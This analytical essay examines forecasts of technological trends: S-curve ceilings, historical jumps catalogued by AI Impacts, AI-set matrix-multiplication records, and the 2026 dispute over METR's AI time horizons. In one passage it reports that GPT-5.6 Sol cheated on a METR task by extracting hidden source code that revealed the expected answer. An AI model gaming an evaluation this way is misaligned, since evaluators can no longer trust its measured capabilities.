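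Wagenvoort and colleagues list AI among the technologies for which such forecasts matter. Their method suits measures of adoption, such as the share of firms that use AI, because nearly all of the 120 histories track adoption. If growth has not visibly slowed, a forecaster should not rely on the ceiling from a fitted curve, and the forecast range should extend further above the median than below it.

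Forecasts from early data can be years off even when the ceiling is known. Wagenvoort took each technology's ceiling from its full record and estimated only the growth rate and the date. With data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median forecast put the 90% mark 12 years too late. With data up to 10%, the median forecast was six years too late. Early data may therefore give poor dates for reaching 50% or 90% even for a share, whose ceiling is known.

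The error factors from the hindcasts don't apply directly to AI. Each describes technologies at a given share of their final level, but nobody knew that share at the time, so someone forecasting AI adoption can't tell whether to use the 5% row or the 50% row. The hindcasts also cover only completed curves. The range for AI should therefore be wider than the calibrated one, by an amount that can't be estimated from the 120 histories.

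The evidence applies less directly to measures of AI capability, most of which have no natural ceiling. The underlying growth rate in the equation can also only fall, so no choice of k, L and β can reproduce a period in which AI speeds up its own development. The model therefore cannot set an upper limit on the speed of takeoff.

For trends that nobody understands well, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *x*) of lasting at least *x* more. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%. Counting from 2017 lowers this to 18%. The post uses the rule to argue against forecasters who expect a trend to flatten just as they are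 analysing it, as in the sigmoid fit to METR's time horizons. The rule gives a rough default for how long a trend will last, but no estimate of the level it will reach.

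## Breakthroughs that earlier trends did not predict

Forecasts based on Lindy's law or fitted S-curves assume that a trend will continue or fade in a regular way, but sometimes a single invention far exceeds what the trend predicted. The more often this happens, the less a forecaster can trust a limit estimated from past data.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, including the airspeed record, in 21 areas of technology. To find technologies that might have progressed abruptly, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched images for graphs with sudden rises. They collected about ninety suggestions. For each candidate, they looked for a measure that the suspected breakthrough should have affected, such as pounds of cotton ginned per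 worker per day. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or only partly examined.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it represents. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms.

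The researchers called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. They called it "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend and not just from a few scattered points.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends on that rate. A sudden doubling equals about 70 years of progress for a measure that had been growing 1% a year, but only one year for a measure that had been doubling annually.

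The study found 88 substantial jumps. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, and ten events caused them.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
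| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
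| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which is 400 years of progress if ships had been growing exponentially. British warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the jump is 11 or 13 years of progress.

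### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, which a craft can't do until it has enough range. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 mph, close to the speed of the best liners of the time, but only for hundreds of feet. Planes then improved in both speed and range, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steady progress in aircraft had produced a jump in the Atlantic record. Grace thinks anyone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen the missile's jump in the same way.

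Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Physicists had believed that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin, and the record temperature was rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. After the discovery of a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect further fast progress. The Egyptian pyramids are a reason not to rely on it, because after a century of rapid gains in height, nobody built anything taller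 for nearly four thousand years.

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by the ratio of the weight of TNT to the weight of explosive needed for the same effect. This ratio rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s, which is two doublings in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945, which is eleven more doublings, and by 1960 the ratio was five million. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

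An S-curve fitted to chemical explosives might have estimated their ceiling quite well, but that ceiling would have been useless as a limit on explosives in general, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to this difference in energy, not to the chain reaction.

Nuclear weapons also had no early period of weak bombs from which to extrapolate. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that they were already worth building when physicists discovered they were possible. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project.

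The jump disappears when explosives are compared by cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. A nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 if the whole cost of the project is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons, since the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. Even so, there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered much more explosive energy per dollar. A very rough estimate for a more recent American programme is $400 a ton, so the large saving came later.

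AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. The nuclear case fits this idea, but the study has too few measures of overall value to test it.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of the chain reaction rather than the increase in explosive power. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015), the relevant event is a pile of nuclear fuel changing from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds more. This comparison is about feedback, so the record of explosive power is not evidence for or against it.

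### Famous advances that lay near the trend

AI Impacts found that penicillin, which seemed a likely source of a jump in syphilis treatment, produced no jump of ten years or more in either deaths or cases. American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug had worked about as well, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take.

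AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is the closest equivalent in AI. In the contest's first two years, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equalled three years of earlier progress if the error rate was falling linearly, four if its logarithm was falling linearly, and six if its reciprocal was rising linearly. Two years of earlier results are too few to show which of these trends fits best.

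None of these figures reaches the ten-year threshold, but that threshold suits slow trends better than fast ones. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, six years of falling AI prices would cut the cost of a given test score by a factor of between 15,000 and one million. If that drop happened overnight, it would still fall short of the study's ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

### How common jumps are

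Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, since people had suggested most of these technologies because they suspected jumps. The figures could also be too low, because some trends covered short periods and may have had jumps outside them. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year.

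The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, read up on each one, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He counted 19 that had a jump, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably had none. Twelve of the jumps were big, which is 24% of the list. Sempere guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

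A reply to Sempere's post checked this guess against AI Impacts' work. The two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. That is more than a third and would raise the 8% to about 10%, though seven cases is a very small sample. Sempere's method is less rigorous than AI Impacts', but his list is a better guide to how often jumps happen in technologies that weren't chosen for having them.

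The best guess is that a large, robust jump during an AI takeoff is unlikely. At 0.1% a year, a given trend has about a 0.3% chance of such a jump during the 2.9 years of Davidson's median takeoff. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if so, a 2% chance each year, which gives less than 2% over the same period. The two AI trends in AI Impacts' study, ImageNet and chess ratings, had no substantial jumps. Another reply to Sempere considered a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. Even this project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend, because computing power for AI was growing so quickly.

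A forecaster can treat a large jump as unlikely in any one AI trend, but can't use a fitted curve as a strict bound, because a single jump would break it. At a 0.1% yearly chance per trend, a hundred trends followed for thirty years would produce about three large jumps, and AI progress depends on many measures at once. Large, robust jumps also accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. Sempere adds that his rates may apply only while humans do the research.

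But most of the jumps were in narrow measures. A new record for bridge spans did not suddenly make transport much cheaper, and a jump on one AI test need not change how much work AI can do.

### Scores for old forecasts

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake and predict breakthroughs that never come. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of eight experts rate these forecasts, and the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90% to 95% to come true.

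About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. The panel rated the forecast of widespread computer use in business highly, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives poorly. Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict. This seems plausible, since a forecaster who trusted the trend could work out roughly when a given use would become affordable.

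Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten years ahead, but the 30% margin allowed them larger errors, up to nine years either way for a thirty-year forecast. An earlier study by her firm, of technology forecasts only, found that forecasts beyond ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

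Extending trends doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scored several futurists and gave Kurzweil, who relied on exponential trends continuing, an accuracy of 7%. Luu also faults him for reading the data optimistically and for expecting computers to solve almost any problem. A correct forecast of computing power can still lead to wrong forecasts of how people will use it.

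These scores cover only events that somebody predicted. A breakthrough missing from every list doesn't lower anyone's hit rate, so the reviews can't show how often breakthroughs surprise forecasters.

### Matrix multiplication

In 2026 the record for the lowest known exponent in matrix multiplication fell suddenly after barely moving for 36 years. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications, an exponent of 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) starts from this method. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, Strassen's method needs about n^2.81 operations, because 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. Since Strassen's result, researchers have tried to find the lowest possible exponent.

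| Date | Best known exponent (selected records) |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.808 |
| 1987 | 2.479 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2021 | 2.37286 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

AI systems at OpenAI set the last two records, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The first proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable gave no explicit algorithm. Within a month, Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

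To convert the jump into years, take the rate of progress from 1990 to August 2026. The exponent fell by 0.0048 in 36 years, or about 0.00013 a year. The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is 0.1212, so

0.1212 / 0.00013 ≈ 900 years

Rounding in the published 1990 figure could change this by about a hundred years. The choice of earlier trend makes a much larger difference.

| Earlier trend | Jump in years of progress |
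|---|---|
| Straight line since 1990 | 900 |
| Exponential decline towards 2 since 1990 | 1,100 |
| Straight line since 2021 | 400 |
| Straight line since 1969 | 16 |

AI Impacts' method would base the trend on the long, nearly flat stretch since 1990, which makes this a large jump. Averaging over the whole record would make it a moderate one. The example isn't evidence of how common jumps are, because it was chosen for its jump.

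A saturating curve would have put the limit almost exactly at the existing record. A simple choice is exponential decay towards a floor F:

ω(t) = F + A e^(−λ(t − 1969))

Here ω is the best exponent in year t, A is the gap between that exponent and the floor F in 1969, and λ is the rate at which the gap shrinks. Fitting the curve through the records of 1969, 1990 and August 2026 gives λ of about 0.21 per year and F of about 2.3712. The fitted curve allows only about 0.000002 of further improvement, but the actual improvement over the next two months was about 60,000 times as large. An S-curve that starts from the usual method's exponent of 3 gives the same floor to four decimal places.

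The record had looked flat for decades, so the ceiling bias in early data can't explain this error. The curve described one family of methods, all refinements of a technique that Strassen introduced in the 1980s. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had reported that this line of work was near its end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) used AI to refine the old approach, but lowered the exponent by only 0.00016, or just over a year of progress at the rate since 1990. OpenAI's proof took a different route, through polynomial multiplication. The long plateau and sudden step resemble the pattern Sood and Tellis found in commercial technologies.

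The effect on ordinary computing is small, and Maier expects no practical change. For tables with a million rows, the lower exponent would mean about a fifth as many operations, all else being equal, but the exponent does not include the fixed overheads that determine whether a method is practical.

Researchers had always known that the exponent could not be below 2, because any method has to write out all n² entries of the answer. Many expected that 2 was achievable. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exact limit is 9/4, which Maier describes as formalised in the proof checker Lean. By that result, the fitted floor of 2.371 was closer to the true exponent than 2 was, but it was too high to be a valid lower bound. The bound of 2 remained valid because the argument for it applies to every possible method, while the curve reflected only the methods people had already tried.

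## The 2026 dispute over AI time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers fitted a saturating curve to METR's AI time horizons and argued that growth might soon level off. By November, METR was reporting much longer horizons, and some critics were instead questioning how much one can infer from them about real work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI systems on tasks that a computer program can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or as an estimate where it has no reliable times. Each AI system attempts each task several times.

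METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. A research note from METR gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person the time t. The 50% time horizon is h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

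If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, or a tenth of the 50% horizon.

This logistic curve plots a single system's success rate, which can't exceed 100%, against task length. A better system's curve is further to the right, and the formula doesn't limit how far right it can be. Dates enter only in the next step, when METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading systems' horizons against their release dates. That line represents exponential growth, and someone who expects an S-curve over time is proposing to replace it.

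A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of just over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

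### Revisions to the trend

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In March of that year, the best system had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

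| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for systems from before 2023. Some of the steepening came from METR lowering its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The new results don't independently confirm the old ones, because the two sets share 155 tasks and some test runs, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

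The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, was about 12 hours. In a research note, METR tested several other reasonable analytical choices. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online lowered the estimate to just over seven hours.

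Another test counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This cut the horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though it could only raise the system's success rate. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its halfway point towards longer tasks.

By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

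METR then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. Earlier in the year, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* had also estimated tenfold annual growth, but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

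### The sigmoid forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI time horizons are levelling off. The paper fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 systems from METR's data that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had tried such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

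The leading systems around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. That should be half the fitted ceiling, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes, with a very wide range, in December 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems.

The early inflection point is due in large part to how the researchers measured errors. They minimised the squared difference between the curve and the horizons in ordinary units of time, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. If a curve is 20% too high for both GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, the errors are about 1 minute and 35 minutes. After squaring, the second error counts about a thousand times as much as the first, but the two count equally when the curve is fitted to logarithms.

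If a curve misses every system by the same percentage, the last four of the 15 contribute more than four-fifths of the total squared error. These four came out between April and November 2025, and their horizons of 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes rose almost linearly. A fit that gives them most of the weight will place them near the middle of an S-curve, where the curve is almost straight. These four results therefore largely determined the conclusion about seven years of progress.

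Fitting the logarithms of time horizons is also debatable, because it gives GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as much influence as the newest system. But forecasters who care about doubling times care about percentage errors, and a logarithmic fit measures those.

### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the slowdown. They split a system's ability into what its base model can do and what it gains from reasoning, the technique of working through a problem in steps before answering. Companies began training models specifically for this in 2024. The horizon of a system released on date d is then

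h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is base capability, r is reasoning capability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. When b and r were both logistic curves, the fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

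Their theorem covers a simplified version in which capability is the product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), x is time, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Up to constant factors, the theorem gives three results:

- Before time 0, f grows exponentially, as e^(kx).
- Between time 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
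- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

The growth rate shows why. A logistic curve σ(u) grows at the proportional rate 1 − σ(u), and the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the growth rate of f is

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket starts near 1 and falls to 0 as its technology matures. With three technologies, the growth rate starts at about 3 and falls to 2, 1 and finally 0. On a chart with few data points, the growth could look exponential for a long time.

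The growth rate in the theorem can only fall, but METR's estimates show growth speeding up after 2023. The fitted model can produce one speed-up because of the 1 inside its bracket. The bracket stays near 1 and contributes no growth while reasoning is negligible, then begins to rise. The theorem leaves out that 1, so it describes the plateau but not the acceleration before it.

Both versions also assume that no third technology arrives. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption produces the plateau, and they leave people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is. As with aircraft engines, one can't estimate that likelihood from a curve fitted to existing methods.

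They compared the fits by average squared error.

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These numbers are poor evidence about which shape is right, because only the single logistic curve was fitted by minimising this error. METR minimised errors in logarithms, and the researchers fitted the base-and-reasoning models to successes and failures on individual tasks. The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. With γ₂ close to zero, that model reduces to a plain exponential, so it should be able to do about as well as METR's curve, yet its error is eight times as large.

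### The outcome

METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The single logistic curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. The corrected figure of 12 hours is more than three times that ceiling, and the 27 hours reported in November is about eight times it.

The base-and-reasoning model predicted a later and higher plateau. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives about five hours in July 2026. Since a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, this model probably levelled off near ten hours. METR's November update also contradicts this forecast, because it showed rapid growth months after the plateau should have begun.

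The harder tasks make the size of the miss uncertain. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling about every eight months, longer than the reported 3.6. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than older ones of the same length. The doubling time is a little over four months when measured from one hour in March 2025. Growth rates are more reliable when all the systems have attempted the same tasks.

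Forecasters who extended the trend did better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March she judged this far too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). If the new tasks are comparable, her original forecast was close and her revision was too high, probably because she reacted to one very uncertain measurement.

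Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had evaluated their models only on the data used to fit them, and that comparing errors across fitting methods wasn't fair. They also had no direct evidence that base and reasoning capabilities multiply. They wrote that continued exponential growth remained plausible, and that they mainly wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile. The conference version has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast.

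### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the sigmoid forecast first place in a mock hall of fame for trends wrongly expected to flatten. He gave third place to United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that steady declines would soon slow. He proposed using Lindy's law instead, under which a trend is expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

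The rule assumes that an observer is equally likely to come across a trend at any point in its life. If the trend has lasted *a* years and will last *T* years in total, then *a*/*T* is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *x* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *x*, which means that *a*/*T* is at most *a*/(*a* + *x*). The probability of that is *a*/(*a* + *x*).

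With 2019 as the start of the trend, the rule gave a 90% chance in February 2026 that the trend would last another nine months. The trend did last, which is evidence against the sigmoid but only weak evidence for the rule, since many other methods would also have predicted it.

The choice of starting date is a bigger problem. Alexander describes the relevant period as the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's trend appears to have become steeper around 2024. Counting from then gives a 50% chance of another change within two years, rather than his 22%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the trend could speed up again.

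Older trends are a harder test of the rule. The population curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960 covered two thousand years, so the rule would have given it about a 97% chance of surviving until 2026, but population growth slowed within decades. The lowest known matrix multiplication exponent had barely moved for 36 years when AI broke the pattern, and the rule would have given that a 0.5% chance of happening within two months. These cases don't refute the rule, because both trends are memorable for having ended.

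A fair test would ask the question in every year of a trend's life. Any trend that eventually ends would pass, because it has longer to go than it has lasted during the first half of its life and less during the second. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on whether forecasters ask at typical moments, and they may not, since people write about trends that have recently become dramatic.

### Four curves with the same past

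The LessWrong analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four curves for the growth of AI ability over time, and all four fitted METR's data about equally well. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Unlike METR's model, the analysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

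| Growth of ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The first three curves give dates for a one-month horizon that differ by less than a year, and dates for a 125-year horizon that differ by two and a half years. The S-curve rarely reaches either horizon. It fit the data, as Ge and colleagues had argued, but so did accelerating curves, so its good fit was no reason to expect a plateau.

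METR's November figures are slightly ahead of all three growing curves. If it doubled every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, around September 2027.

An accelerating curve can also be a hyperbola, like Roodman's. A 2025 analysis found that a hyperbola fitted METR's data with about a sixth of an exponential's squared error. But the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in raw time horizons. When both curves were fitted to raw time horizons, the exponential had half the hyperbola's error, and the analyst accepted the correction. The choice between raw and logarithmic errors had produced evidence for an imminent explosion in this case and for an imminent plateau in the other.

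METR also found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for systems released up to March 2025. The LessWrong reanalysis tried a hyperbola too, but the data barely changed the prior estimate of when the curve would reach infinity. These results don't rule out later acceleration, but the existing record can't be used to estimate when it would happen.

### Is an hour always an hour?

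These disputes rest on the assumption that doubling the horizon represents the same amount of progress whatever the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's.

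Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A small gain in ability can therefore take a system from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. The leading horizon moved through most of this flat stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent progress in those years may come from measuring ability by task length. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because every leading system's horizon has been well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

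Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as degrees are for temperature. Forecasters need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. In the sigmoid forecast, for example, growth in the horizon in minutes accelerates until the inflection point in June 2025 and then slows, but growth in the logarithm of the horizon slows from the start. Whether progress was accelerating in 2024 therefore depends on which of the two is closer to ability.

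Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates of task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

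### Horizons on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that benchmark time horizons have grown quickly but denies that they describe real work. He compares figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI with extrapolations of METR's chart, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations convert scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons.

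For the leading systems on 1 September 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

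The largest of these gaps exaggerates the disagreement with METR, because Naam's 26.7 hours is a converted figure for 80% success, while METR's 27 hours was measured at 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, METR's latest result corresponds to an 80% horizon of nearly three hours. That is still about 13 times OpenAI's internal figure, but the gap is a tenth of the one in Naam's comparison.

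METR already concedes much of the point about levels in its FAQ. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and AI did worse on the messier ones. Performance also fell substantially when METR judged results as a whole instead of with an automatic test. The people whose times set the task lengths were like new hires, so they probably took longer than employees with more background knowledge would. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. However, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, which conflicts with Naam's claim about growth.

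Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for the conversion, which would weaken his comparison but not change the short internal horizons. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative.

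The remaining objection is that some of the real tasks were impossible. Suppose 15% of staff requests were. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a system would need to complete 94% of the possible ones. In METR's formula with β at 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would then be a tenth of what it would be on the possible tasks alone. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore produce most of a 13-fold gap, though the actual share would have to come from the companies' records.

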